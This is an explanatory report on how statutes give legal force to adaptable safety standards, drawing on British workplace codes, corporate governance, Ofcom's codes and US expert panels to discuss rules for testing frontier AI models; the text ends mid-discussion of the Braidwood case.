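# Binding but adaptable AI safety standards set by regulators and advisory bodies

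## What makes a standard binding and what makes it adaptable

A binding but adaptable safety standard is a technical document that an expert body writes and revises. A statute attaches legal consequences to it. Lawmakers use this design when the right precautions depend on technical details that change faster than legislatures can amend statutes. Britain has regulated workplaces this way since 1974. The European Union does something similar for product safety, and judges in England and Wales sentence offenders under guidelines that a council drafts. Lawmakers are now applying the design to companies that train the most capable AI models.

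The design has three parts. A statute sets a short, general primary duty. An expert body, the standard-setter, then writes the safety standard, a detailed document on how to meet that duty. The standard-setter may be a regulator, a commission or an advisory panel. Finally, a clause in the statute fixes the standard's legal effect, meaning the legal consequences of following it or failing to. This division of labour suits duties with open wording. British workplace regulations, for example, use phrases like "suitable and sufficient", and a code of practice can illustrate what such a phrase requires in particular circumstances, according to a leaflet from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

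The AI laws target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They usually identify these companies by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶ and, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk, so *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a chapter by Jonas Schuett and colleagues on regulating frontier AI, treats such thresholds as a first filter.

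Suppose a statute requires every frontier developer to test each new model, before release, for whether it helps people make biological weapons. This duty is hypothetical, but real ones come close. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires providers to evaluate models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and to try to provoke dangerous behaviour. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that helps someone create or release a biological weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

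The standard-setter in the invented case prescribes one test. Two groups of people with no laboratory training plan the same set of laboratory tasks, one group with the model and the other with only a search engine, and the developer compares their scores. The developer would rather have a panel of virologists question the model for two weeks instead, because experts can steer it towards dangerous knowledge that beginners would never think to ask for. The clause about legal effect determines whether the developer may do so and who has to prove what in a dispute.

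### Six grades of legal effect

Ordinary guidance is not binding. In *Legal status of HSE guidance and ACOPs*, HSE (2024) tells employers that they are free to take other action instead of following its ordinary guidance, although those who follow it will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. If the prescribed test were guidance of this sort, the developer could ignore it without having to explain why to anyone.

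At the lowest real grade, a party must consider the standard but need not follow it. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Sentencing guidelines* explains that trial judges in New South Wales have this duty toward guideline judgments, in which a higher court sets out how to sentence a type of offence. Under such a duty, the developer would have to study and weigh the two-group test, and would be wise to keep a record of this, but could then use the virologists' test instead. A regulator who objected would have to prove either that the developer never considered the standard or that the virologists' test fell short of the primary duty.

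Under comply or explain, the developer must run the prescribed test or state publicly why it did not. The regulator can act against a developer that does neither, but it cannot act merely because the stated reasons are poor, unless the statute sets some requirement for their quality. Otherwise, customers, journalists and rival scientists judge the reasons. The label on a duty is a bad guide to how strictly it binds. A sentencing provision in the Irish Statute Book obliges courts only to "have regard to" guidelines, which sounds like the weakest kind of duty. However, the same sentence allows a court to disregard them only where having regard to them would be contrary to the interests of justice, and requires the court to give its reasons.

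The third grade shifts the burden of proof. Under Section 17 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, failing to follow an approved code of practice is not in itself an offence. But if the prosecution proves that an employer did not follow a relevant part of the code, the criminal court must treat the matter in question as proved, unless the employer satisfies the court that he complied with the law in some other way. In the invented case, the regulator has to prove only that the developer skipped the two-group comparison. The developer must then show that two weeks of questioning by virologists met the primary duty. This matters most when the science is unsettled, because if neither side can establish whether the virologists' method works, the developer loses, whereas under the two weaker grades it would have won.

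A presumption of conformity instead rewards compliance with a standard. It applies to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product complying with it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, public authorities then carry the burden of disproving conformity. So a developer that ran the two-group test could release its model with some confidence, and a regulator who still thought the testing inadequate would have to prove it.

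Under a bare presumption, the developer with the virologists gives up the protection but is otherwise where it would be with no standard at all, which is a gentler position than a burden-shifting code would put it in. A presumption belongs higher on the scale only because of what can come with it. Under the European Union's Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Following the standard therefore protects a provider, and departing from it means having to show that other means are adequate. The British scheme has much the same combination, because HSE assures employers that following an approved code is enough on the matters the code covers, although section 17 itself contains no such presumption.

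In the next grade, a developer can no longer justify departing from the standard by showing that its own test is equally good. Section 59 of the English Sentencing Code requires every court to follow relevant guidelines unless it is satisfied that doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. The Sentencing Council, which publishes the guidelines, adds that a court must state its reasons when it goes outside the range for an offence. A statute for developers might make an exception where the prescribed test would spread hazardous information. The developer would then have to prove that this exception applied, and the quality of its virologists would not matter. An exception as wide as "the interests of justice" allows most good reasons for departing from a standard, while a narrow technical exception could allow almost none.

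This grade also transfers badly from courts to companies. Under section 59, the court that departs from the guideline itself decides whether departure is right. That is tolerable for a judge, who has no stake in the sentence, but a developer has a large stake in its release date. A statute that borrowed the English wording would therefore need to specify whether the regulator must accept the exception before release or may only contest it afterwards.

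A standard of the top grade must be followed without exception. In its notes on proof, HSE explains that the word "shall" in a British safety statute imposes an absolute obligation, and that a defendant cannot plead that the act was impracticable, difficult or even impossible. Under a standard of this grade, the developer must run the two-group test. It may also bring in its virologists at its own expense, but if it does so instead of running the test, the regulator needs to prove only that the developer did not run the prescribed test.

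### How a standard changes

Two years later, models might be able to operate laboratory software by themselves, and a test that compares plans written by people would then miss the main danger. The harm from the outdated standard would depend on its grade. Under a burden-shifting code, a developer with a better test can switch to it at once and defend the choice if challenged. Under a standard that allows no exceptions, the developer must keep running the old test until somebody rewrites the standard, and may well treat that test as all the law requires. Freedom to depart from a standard therefore helps it adapt, though careless developers can use that freedom as easily as careful ones. The less of it a statute allows, the more the statute needs a reliable way to revise the standard, and five ways are in common use.

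The simplest way to adapt a standard is for the regulator to reissue it. Section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets HSE revise all or part of a code after consultation and with a minister's consent. The Act's references to an approved code mean the latest approved version, so a revision changes what employers are judged against without a vote in Parliament. HSE can also withdraw its approval by a notice that gives an end date. Section 17 applies to a code in force at the time of the alleged offence, so a developer under a similar law would be judged by the test in the standard when it released its model, not by a better one introduced later.

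Section 16 allows HSE to revise a code but does not require it to review old ones. A review clause requires the standard-setter to re-examine the standard by a set date or after a set event. In the invented case, the event might be the first model that can complete the test's laboratory tasks without a human. The review may leave the text unchanged.

Some legislatures keep a veto over amendments to a standard. The standard-setter sends them each amendment, which takes effect after a waiting period unless they object. Amendments to the US federal sentencing guidelines work like this. The process suits a busy legislature because it doesn't have to act for a change to take effect, but the wait can last for months, and a developer may release more than one model in that time.

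Referring to the current version of an outside standard is faster. Section 15 of the 1974 Act lets regulations cite a document "as revised or re-issued from time to time", so the outside body changes the law by publishing a new edition. Nobody in government has to approve the new text, which makes the method fast but is also the obvious objection to it. Under section 16, by contrast, HSE has to approve each revision of a code written by others before it counts. The AI Act's phrase about protocols "reflecting the state of the art" allows even faster change, because the duty changes whenever good practice does, without a new edition. The drawback is that each case involves an argument about what the state of the art was on the day.

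Lastly, a standard can carry an expiry date, after which it lapses unless the standard-setter renews it. The 1974 Act permits time limits on exemptions from safety requirements, and a legislature can set one for a whole standard. An expiry date reliably removes outdated text but does not provide a replacement. If the two-group test lapsed, the primary duty would survive without any detail, and the regulator would have to prove from first principles that two weeks with virologists was inadequate. An understaffed standard-setter could therefore weaken the law just by missing a renewal deadline.

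### Principles and rules

A standard's legal effect is separate from its specificity. A principle states a general aim and leaves whoever applies it to decide what it requires, while a rule is specific enough that its drafters have already decided. *From Principles to Rules* gives "drive at a reasonable speed" as an example of a principle and a motorway limit of 70 miles per hour as an example of a rule. For AI, its example of a principle is that systems should be safe and secure, and its example of a rule is that developers must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. In the invented case, the two-group comparison is a rule, but the primary duty is close to a principle because it leaves open how much help is too much and what counts as a test.

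Most real requirements fall somewhere between detailed rules and general principles. Schuett and colleagues advise judging specificity one requirement at a time, because a single regime can be exact about one matter and general about the next. Specificity can also change over time. Nuclear regulators in the United States began with detailed requirements for power plants, but moved towards principles from the 1990s because the requirements had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and people still found them too burdensome. Elsewhere, requirements become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators write it down.

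The chapter deliberately leaves aside how binding a requirement is, and that question is worth keeping separate from how specific it is. HSE's example of an absolute "shall" is every employee's duty to take "reasonable care" for their own safety and other people's, which is about as binding as law gets but not at all specific. Ordinary guidance can contain exact technical information that employers are free to disregard. Anyone who asks whether an AI safety standard is "strict" may be asking how binding it is or how specific it is.

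The word "standard" can be confusing because legal theorists often use it for what this report calls a principle. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the usual reference on the economics of choosing between the two, defines "rules" as laws that get their content before people act and "standards" as laws that get it afterwards. By these definitions, "reasonable speed" is a standard, and most of the text in a detailed safety standard consists of rules. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) also distinguishes how much detail a law has from when somebody supplies that detail. A flat speed limit is simple and fixed in advance, while a court that weighs a dozen circumstances after a crash applies a complex test that nobody had written down.

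In Kaplow's account, a court decides after the event what a principle requires. When a principle binds a frontier developer, the developer makes that decision first, when it chooses a test, and a regulator or court may be able to review the choice only once the model is in use.

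## Codes of practice for firms, from 1974

British employers have had to make that kind of first decision since 1974. Before then, Parliament and government departments largely decided for them, through regulations so detailed that even inspectors had trouble finding their way through them. In 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the whole system. The Robens report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), led to the Act of 1974 and to the approved codes of practice that still support it.

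### The case against detailed rules

The committee first complained that Britain had too much safety law. Nine groups of statutes covered different kinds of workplace, with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules beneath them, yet about five million workers had no protection under any of them. Much of the text was obsolete. Regulations from 1921 governed a lead-making process that manufacturers no longer used, and a set from 1902 dealt with the manufacture of felt hats. New factory regulations took five years on average to go from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen, because departments consulted repeatedly to avoid a formal objection that would force a public inquiry.

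Newer rules might not have helped much either. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and counted 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 came from clear breaches of regulations. Most of the accidents involved working habits, untidy sites and human error. The committee also believed that a mass of rules encouraged managers and workers to leave safety to the inspectors.

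It therefore proposed that regulations should state objectives and that separate codes should describe methods, since methods change more often. Air pollution inspectors already worked this way. The Alkali Act required factories to use "the best practicable means" of preventing offensive fumes. The chief inspector discussed the technical possibilities with everyone concerned and then published standards, and a factory that met them was presumed to meet the requirement.

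The Robens committee wanted the regulator to choose between codes and regulations case by case, asking whether anyone could describe the danger and the precautions precisely, whether either was likely to change, and whether a satisfactory code existed or could be ready quickly. Reported accidents at power presses, in which workers often lost a hand or fingers, fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971 after specific regulations came in in 1965. The committee took this as strong evidence for the regulations, though not as proof. By its criteria, power presses are well suited to regulations, but evaluations of AI models for dangerous capabilities would be poorly suited, because the danger and the best way of testing for it both keep changing.

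The Trades Union Congress at first flatly rejected replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, according to *Reflections on Robens*, a history of the inquiry (Ashton, 2022). It also wanted more inspectors and higher fines, which the committee seems to have dismissed quickly. J. T. Price, an MP, told the Commons that substituting codes for mandatory rules was one of the report's most controversial aspects (Hansard, 1972). Witnesses had raised the same worry with the committee, fearing that codes would be hard to enforce in exactly the cases that needed strict enforcement. The committee also admitted that Parliament would lose some direct control, but thought this inevitable because Parliament had no time to scrutinise most technical safety rules anyway. In the end the unions and the employers' confederation wrote jointly to the minister to ask for early legislation.

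### How an approved code works

The primary duty in the 1974 Act requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of their employees. *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, a government-commissioned review (Löfstedt, 2011), quotes a 1949 judgment for the settled meaning of "reasonably practicable". The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may leave the risk in place only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to it. This is purely a principle, and few small employers could say with confidence what it requires of them on a given day.

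Approved codes supply the detail, and section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets HSE write a code itself or adopt all or part of one written by somebody else, such as a trade body. Before approving a code, HSE must consult the government departments and other bodies it considers appropriate, along with any the minister has told it to consult, and then obtain the minister's consent. It then issues a written notice identifying the code, the date approval takes effect and the legal provisions the code covers.

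Section 17 shifts the burden of proof only after the court has settled two points. Suppose regulations require employers to keep lifting equipment safe, and an approved code calls for every chain to be examined every six months. A chain snaps, and HSE prosecutes the employer for breaching the regulations. The court first checks that HSE had approved a code for that regulation by the date of the accident. It then decides whether the passage about chains is relevant to something the prosecution has to prove. If it is, and the prosecution proves that the employer missed an examination, the employer must show that he kept the equipment safe in some other way, perhaps with sensors that measured the strain on the chain at every lift. The burden shifts only in criminal cases, and a missed examination does not by itself make the employer liable in a civil case.

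The Robens report had proposed a milder approach, in which inspectors should take approved codes into account when ordering improvements and tribunals should admit them as evidence. Parliament instead shifted the burden of proof, which largely addressed the worry about enforcement while still letting competent employers use a better method.

### What happened to safety

About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain when Robens reported. By 2010/11 the annual figure for workers was 171, according to Löfstedt. These totals don't show whether flexible codes work better than fixed rules, because the fatality rate in factories had already fallen under the detailed rules that Robens criticised, from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s. Whole industries have also disappeared since 1972, as Ashton points out. Accidents are only part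 of the harm, since Löfstedt cites an estimate of 8,000 cancer deaths a year from past exposure to dangerous substances at work. He found few studies robust enough to measure what the regulations had achieved. Some scholars judge the whole period harshly. In *Work and Health*, Brodie (2025) reviews a book subtitled *50 Years of Regulatory Failure* and accepts its account of stark deficiencies in the current system.

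The rules on working at height allow a closer comparison between a specific rule and a general duty. Until 2005, construction firms had to use particular types of equipment for work at or above two metres. When the regulator consulted on keeping this threshold, the industry split about evenly. The regulator dropped it, and employers in every sector now have to assess the risk of a fall from any height. Löfstedt reports that in 2010/11 falls from below two metres caused 2,949 major injuries, compared with 475 from greater heights, so a rule focused on high places neglected most of the serious injuries. An evaluation found that many employers had changed how they managed such work after the new regulations, but that very few managers understood what the regulations required. Some employers complained that the law might now cover a person standing on the bottom rung of a stepladder. The general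 duty covers many accidents that the two-metre rule missed, but it is less clear. A good code ought to remove much of the confusion, provided that somebody keeps it readable and up to date.

### Codes that nobody revised

By 2011 HSE had 53 approved codes. Löfstedt, a professor of risk management, took evidence from more than 250 respondents and concluded that there was no case for radically changing the law. Employers and unions supported the codes in principle, but some codes were out of date, and others were too long, technical and complex for the small firms that most needed them. Mondaq's *Approved Codes Of Practice* quotes him as saying at a briefing the following January, "Frankly, I don't understand it... and I'm a professor!" The injury lawyers' association APIL complained that years of amendments by the government and the EU had left the codes disjointed.

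A government review had already found in 1994 that people did not generally understand the codes' limited role, and it committed the regulator to re-examining their coverage, style, content and practical value. Seventeen years later Löfstedt recommended much the same exercise. The episode is a good argument for a review clause, which section 16 lacks. A neglected code for power presses or ladders can remain partly useful after a decade because the equipment changes slowly, but one for testing AI models might be useless after a year.

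Löfstedt asked for the first phase of the review to finish by June 2012, and that summer HSE opened a three-month consultation. It proposed to revise, merge or withdraw 15 codes by the end of 2013, and to make minor changes or none to another 15 by 2014. According to HRreview's *HSE opens consultation on revision of ACoPs*, it also wanted to limit every code to 32 pages. Its boldest proposal was to replace the code on managing health and safety, which covered risk assessment in nearly every workplace, with several pieces of shorter, more specific guidance. This would make the advice easier to read but weaken its legal effect, because section 17 doesn't apply to guidance. Prosecutors could no longer rely on a breach of the code and would have to prove from the beginning that an employer's risk assessment was inadequate.

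The difference between code and guidance matters so much in court that the labels have to be right. HSE prints both in the same booklets, and respondents told Löfstedt that they found it hard to tell regulations, code and guidance apart. HSE itself made a mistake at least once, when it labelled three paragraphs of guidance as approved code in an October 2014 booklet on consulting workers. It did not correct the online copy until the following February. Before the correction, employers who read those paragraphs had reason to think the burden of proof would shift to them if they departed from the advice.

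Löfstedt thought the bigger problem was how firms applied the law. Employers must assess their risks in proportion to the danger, but they need to record only the significant findings. Many businesses nevertheless produced or bought long documents covering every conceivable hazard, sometimes at the expense of controlling the serious ones. No regulation required annual tests of portable electrical appliances, but firms had their kettles and microwaves tested every year. He traced this partly to fear of being sued and partly to outside consultants who encouraged unnecessary paperwork. Firms needed confidence in their own judgement to depart from a code, and small firms with no safety specialist often lacked it, so they bought a standard document instead. He suggested that small firms may have benefited from the more prescriptive style of European legislation, because it specified what they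 had to do.

The freedom to depart from a code is therefore most useful to firms with their own experts. Frontier developers have such experts, as large chemical companies do. Their lawyers may still prefer to document compliance with the code rather than use a better test that departs from it.

### Comply or explain in the boardroom

Listed companies in Britain work under a lighter arrangement. After several corporate scandals, a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code of good practice for company boards in 1992. The London Stock Exchange then required listed companies to state in their annual reports whether they followed the code and to explain any departures. Cadbury's code has since become the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the accounting and audit regulator, revises every few years. Companies must explain how they have applied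 the code's broad principles, but they may depart from its specific provisions if they explain why. Under two of the provisions, the same person should not be both chair and chief executive, and a chair should not normally stay on the board for more than nine years.

No court decides whether an explanation is good enough. In theory, shareholders will read it and, if they are unimpressed, vote against the directors or sell their shares. This approach is attractive because a family-controlled company and a bank need different boards, and shareholders, whose money is at stake, seem well placed to judge whether an unusual arrangement makes sense.

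Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud tested the theory in *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010). They collected the governance statements of 245 non-financial listed companies from 1998 to 2004 and examined separately how far each company complied with the code and how informative its reasons were where it did not. Compliance rose over the period, which on its own would have suggested that the system was a success. But companies that departed from the code frequently gave standard explanations that could have appeared in any company's report, so shareholders learned nothing from them about the particular company.

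A related paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (Arcot and Bruno, 2007), examined the performance of British companies over the same years. Companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons of their own did better than all the others, while adherence alone did not necessarily improve results. This suggests that a regulator who treats every departure as a warning sign will often target the wrong companies. It doesn't prove that departures cause success, since well-run companies may simply be better at explaining themselves.

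Companies still face pressure to comply rather than explain. An investor who holds shares in hundreds of companies can check in seconds whether each one complies, but needs much longer to judge an explanation. Directors who know this have little reason to write a good one, and some will comply with a provision that doesn't suit their company to avoid having to explain. In January 2020 the FRC's chief executive, Sir Jon Thompson, warned that companies which concentrated on box-ticking were paying lip service to the spirit of the code. To address this problem, one principle of the 2024 code asks boards to give a clear explanation when they report a departure. But if a company's reasons are poor, the FRC still cannot make it change its board.

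Workplace codes and the governance code both produced copying, but empty explanations are a particular weakness of comply or explain. An employer who departs from an approved workplace code may have to defend the method before a judge, where evasive wording won't help, whereas a company that departs from the governance code has to persuade shareholders, who may never read its explanation. Flexible standards work best when the person who reads the reasons understands the subject and can act on a bad answer. Shareholders can at least see their own losses, but most people at risk from an unsafe AI model hold no shares in its developer, so a public explanation would protect them less unless a regulator also judged it.

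### Ofcom's codes for online services

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services such as social networks and search engines to assess the risks of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it, with further duties to protect children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes that recommend specific measures for different kinds and sizes of service. It can fine a provider that breaches its duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

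Under section 49, a provider that adopts the measures a code recommends for a duty is treated as complying with that duty. This is stronger than the presumption of conformity in European product law, because Ofcom cannot rebut it by showing that the measures did not work. The protection covers only duties for which a code recommends measures, and the provider must still assess its own risks properly.

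Providers may use other measures instead, and under section 50 failing to follow a code does not in itself make them liable. But a provider that uses other measures must keep a written record of which recommended measures it has not taken, what it has done instead and how this satisfies the duty. The record must also cover how the provider took account of users' freedom of expression and privacy. It resembles the explanation in a company's annual report, but Ofcom can demand to see it, has staff who understand the technology, and can impose a penalty if the alternative falls short. Copying wording from another firm's record would therefore be risky.

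To amend a code, Ofcom prepares a draft and consults, among others, representatives of providers, users and victims of online harm. It then sends the draft to the Secretary of State, who can direct changes on limited grounds such as national security and public safety. Otherwise, the minister lays the draft before Parliament, where either House has 40 days to reject it. If neither does, Ofcom issues the amended code, which takes effect 21 days later. Ofcom can skip most of these steps if the minister agrees that an amendment is minor.

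The first codes on illegal content came into force in March 2025, about sixteen months after Ofcom first consulted on them, and the codes on protecting children followed in July. In June 2025 Ofcom was already proposing additions, including protections for children who livestream, wider use of software that detects known terrorist material and intimate images shared without consent, and plans for handling surges of illegal content in a crisis. It expected to make final decisions in 2026. A year or so for a substantial revision is far better than the five years that Robens complained of, but it is still slow compared with how quickly the regulated services change.

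Delay in revising the code matters more here than under the 1974 Act, because a provider that copies the code is fully protected until Ofcom changes it, even if its engineers know of a better method. If the provider uses that method instead of a recommended measure, it has to write the record, defend it and risk Ofcom disagreeing, so most lawyers would advise copying the code. That is probably the right result for a small forum, since a competent regulator's measures are likely to be better than any its volunteers would devise. But a large platform often knows more than Ofcom about how people abuse its service, and section 49 gives it little reason to act on that knowledge before Ofcom next revises the code.

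## Expert panels that regulators must consult or answer, from 1957

HSE and Ofcom consult widely before they issue a code, but neither has to follow the responses. Other statutes name a panel of outside experts and, depending on the statute, require officials to answer its advice in public, put it into effect, or only receive it before deciding. A panel can be much weaker in practice than its statute suggests, because the official it advises usually appoints its members and can often dismiss them.

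### A duty to answer

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common air pollutants, including lead, ozone and fine particles, and states must meet them by regulating factories, power plants and vehicles. The EPA's primary duty under the Clean Air Act is to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, without considering cost, as the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards* explains.

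In 1977 Congress added a review clause and an expert panel. The U.S. Code (2011) requires EPA's Administrator to thoroughly review the standards by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and to revise them as appropriate. The Administrator must also appoint an independent committee of seven, including a physician, a representative of the states' air pollution agencies and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. This committee, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), reviews the standards on its own five-year cycle, relying on panels of specialists in each pollutant.

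In a typical review, EPA staff summarise the research in one document and set out the options in another, and CASAC comments on drafts of both, often more than once. The Administrator then proposes a standard, takes public comments and issues the final rule. The proposal must summarise CASAC's advice and explain why if it differs from that advice "in any important respect". This is "comply or explain" applied to the regulator. Judges can send the standard back if the explanation is poor.

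In 2006 CASAC wanted EPA to lower the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 13 or 14, but the Administrator kept it at 15. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), CASAC had worked quietly for nearly 30 years but was now sharply criticising several of EPA's decisions. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington returned the standard to EPA because the agency had not adequately explained why 15 was low enough to protect the public. EPA lowered the limit to 12 in a rule it published in January 2013.

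EPA fared better with ozone. The committee had recommended a limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion, and in 2008 EPA chose 75. The same court upheld that limit in *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), partly because CASAC had not made clear whether its range rested on scientific findings or on a policy judgement about how much safety was enough. If the committee had found that people were likely to suffer harm at 70, EPA would have needed a much stronger justification for its choice. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls agreement with CASAC "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a standard to survive in court. The ozone case shows this is an exaggeration, but a regulator that departs from its panel on a scientific question clearly takes a legal risk.

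A panel on AI testing would have the same reason to keep its findings separate from its preferences. If it reported that the two-group comparison of laboratory plans misses models that can run laboratory software by themselves, the regulator would need evidence to disagree. But if the panel only urged a lower limit on how much help a model may give, the regulator could reply that this was a policy choice for the regulator to make.

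### The five-year review

EPA has rarely met the five-year deadline. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), an audit for Congress, found that EPA had reviewed and updated only one standard by the first deadline, at the end of 1980. *EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence* (Yeatman, 2013) lists the later reviews with their dates. Yeatman worked for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that opposes much of what EPA does, but anyone can check his dates against the published rules. EPA completed 13 reviews between 1993 and mid-2013, 12 of them late. The delays ranged from about 15 months to 25 years, and half were longer than eight years.

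The 25-year delay concerned EPA's limit on lead, set at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978. EPA had never completed a review of the limit when an environmental group sued in 2004. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum and Order* (2005) shows how much a judge can do in such a case. EPA conceded that it had broken the law, so the parties argued only about the timetable. EPA wanted more than four and a half years, nearly as long as the interval between reviews. The plaintiffs proposed a schedule ending in May 2006, but some of its dates had passed by the time the judge ruled.

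The judge found that EPA had "blatantly disregarded" its mandate, but he refused to punish it with deadlines too short for careful work. He set dates for each draft and a September 2008 deadline for the final rule, and awarded the plaintiffs their legal fees. After examining the evidence, EPA finished the rule that autumn and cut the limit to 0.15, a tenth of the limit the states had been working to for years.

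In other cases EPA settled. A decree it negotiated over nitrogen and sulfur oxides (EPA, 2007) required it to send the plaintiffs a progress report every sixty days. Ten years later it needed another settlement. EPA's *Consent Decree Establishing Schedule for Final ISA, and Proposed and Final Rulemakings* (2017) set dates for the next reviews of nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide. Yeatman objects that such settlements let campaign groups decide how an overstretched agency spends its time, while the states that must carry out the standards have no say. He has a point about priorities, although the groups were asking EPA to do what Congress had already ordered.

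Pressure to meet a deadline can also lead an agency to set advice aside. EPA disbanded its specialist panel on particles in 2018. In April 2019 CASAC told the agency that the range of evidence "exceeds the expertise" of its seven members, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). In 2020 EPA was determined to finish its ozone review that year. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* records that the Administrator wrote to CASAC's chair, Tony Cox, that EPA would not address many of the committee's more substantial comments in that cycle.

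By April 2026 five of the six reviews were overdue again, and nobody had sued to force any of them. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) explains that environmental groups would rather have no review than one by the current administration, because they expect to dislike the result. In 2024 EPA lowered the sixth standard, for fine particles, to 9 micrograms. It has since stopped defending that limit and asked a court to strike it down, which would restore the older, weaker one.

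A review clause that depends on lawsuits therefore works only while somebody with the money to sue also trusts the reviewer. Frontier developers release models every few months, so a standard for testing them would need much more frequent reviews than the Clean Air Act requires, and a regulator with EPA's record would miss even more reviews. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by letting a panel's advice change the law even if the regulator hasn't begun a review.

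### Advice that takes effect automatically

Regulations in force since 2009 require England's health secretary to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the NHS implements certain recommendations of the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), the panel that advises British health ministers on vaccines. The duty applies only if the health secretary referred the question to the committee, the recommendation concerns a national vaccination programme, and an assessment shows that the vaccine is cost-effective. It does not cover vaccines for travel or for particular occupations.

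These conditions matter because the committee's recommendations in effect commit public money. In March 2014 it recommended a meningitis B vaccine for infants, provided the government could buy it at a cost-effective price. Ministers and the manufacturer took a year to agree on a price, and vaccination began in September 2015. The duty also leaves ministers free to act when the committee makes no recommendation. In September 2021 it declined to recommend Covid vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15 because it thought the health benefit too small. Ministers then asked the four chief medical officers, who also considered the disruption to schooling and supported vaccination. The programme went ahead.

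In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private health plans to cover, at no charge to the patient, any vaccine recommended by the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), once the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts the recommendation. Plans must also cover, on the same terms, services such as cancer screening if the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts in primary care and prevention, gives them an "A" or a "B" grade. The two panels' recommendations keep the list of covered services up to date without Congress having to amend the law.

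Insurers get time to adjust to new vaccine recommendations. For calendar-year health plans, a recommendation made in December 2026 could require coverage from January 2028, but one made a month later might not require it until January 2029, according to International Business Times UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*. Congress set a shorter deadline for Covid vaccines, which insurers must cover within 15 days of a recommendation. An AI statute could likewise give developers a year to adopt an ordinary change to a test and only days to adopt an urgent one.

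Other laws depend on ACIP. *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, from the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, lists Medicaid, veterans' benefits and the programme that supplies free vaccines to poorer children. The government has nevertheless argued in court that ACIP is a "purely advisory entity". That describes its formal relationship with the CDC director fairly well, but not the effect of its recommendations on insurers.

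### A regulator that keeps the decision

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, must consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards but may overrule it. The committee reviews every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor. After the NRC's staff assess an application, the committee examines the design and the staff's work and reports to the commissioners, who decide.

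Congress wrote the committee into the statute because of a dispute in 1956. The committee had warned the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, that nobody had enough information to be sure that a fast reactor planned near Detroit would be safe for the public. The AEC allowed construction anyway and withheld the report. In 1957 Congress made the committee's review compulsory and required the AEC to release the committee's reports on licence applications. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the Detroit reactor's coolant and part of its fuel melted, but nobody was injured.

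This arrangement suits decisions about individual products, because the regulator can weigh the panel's report against the rest of the file and remains responsible if the decision is wrong. Opponents of a licence can also cite a published warning at hearings. But the commissioners can disagree with the report and still issue the licence. Similarly, the AI Act's scientific panel can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model but cannot make the Commission act. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the reactor committee to the statutory minimum and to focus its reviews on novel questions.

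### Why binding advice needs a supervisor

If a panel's advice binds people, its members exercise government power, and the US Constitution restricts who may do that. Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let department heads appoint inferior officers, who work under a principal officer's direction and supervision.

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) was about whether the Preventive Services Task Force met this requirement. Braidwood, a Christian-owned business in Texas, objected to paying for insurance that covered HIV-prevention drugs, which the Task Force had rated "A". It argued that the members were principal officers because nobody could overrule them, and that their appointments were invalid without the Senate's consent. The statute seemed to support this argument, since it describes the members as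 independent and, "to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure".

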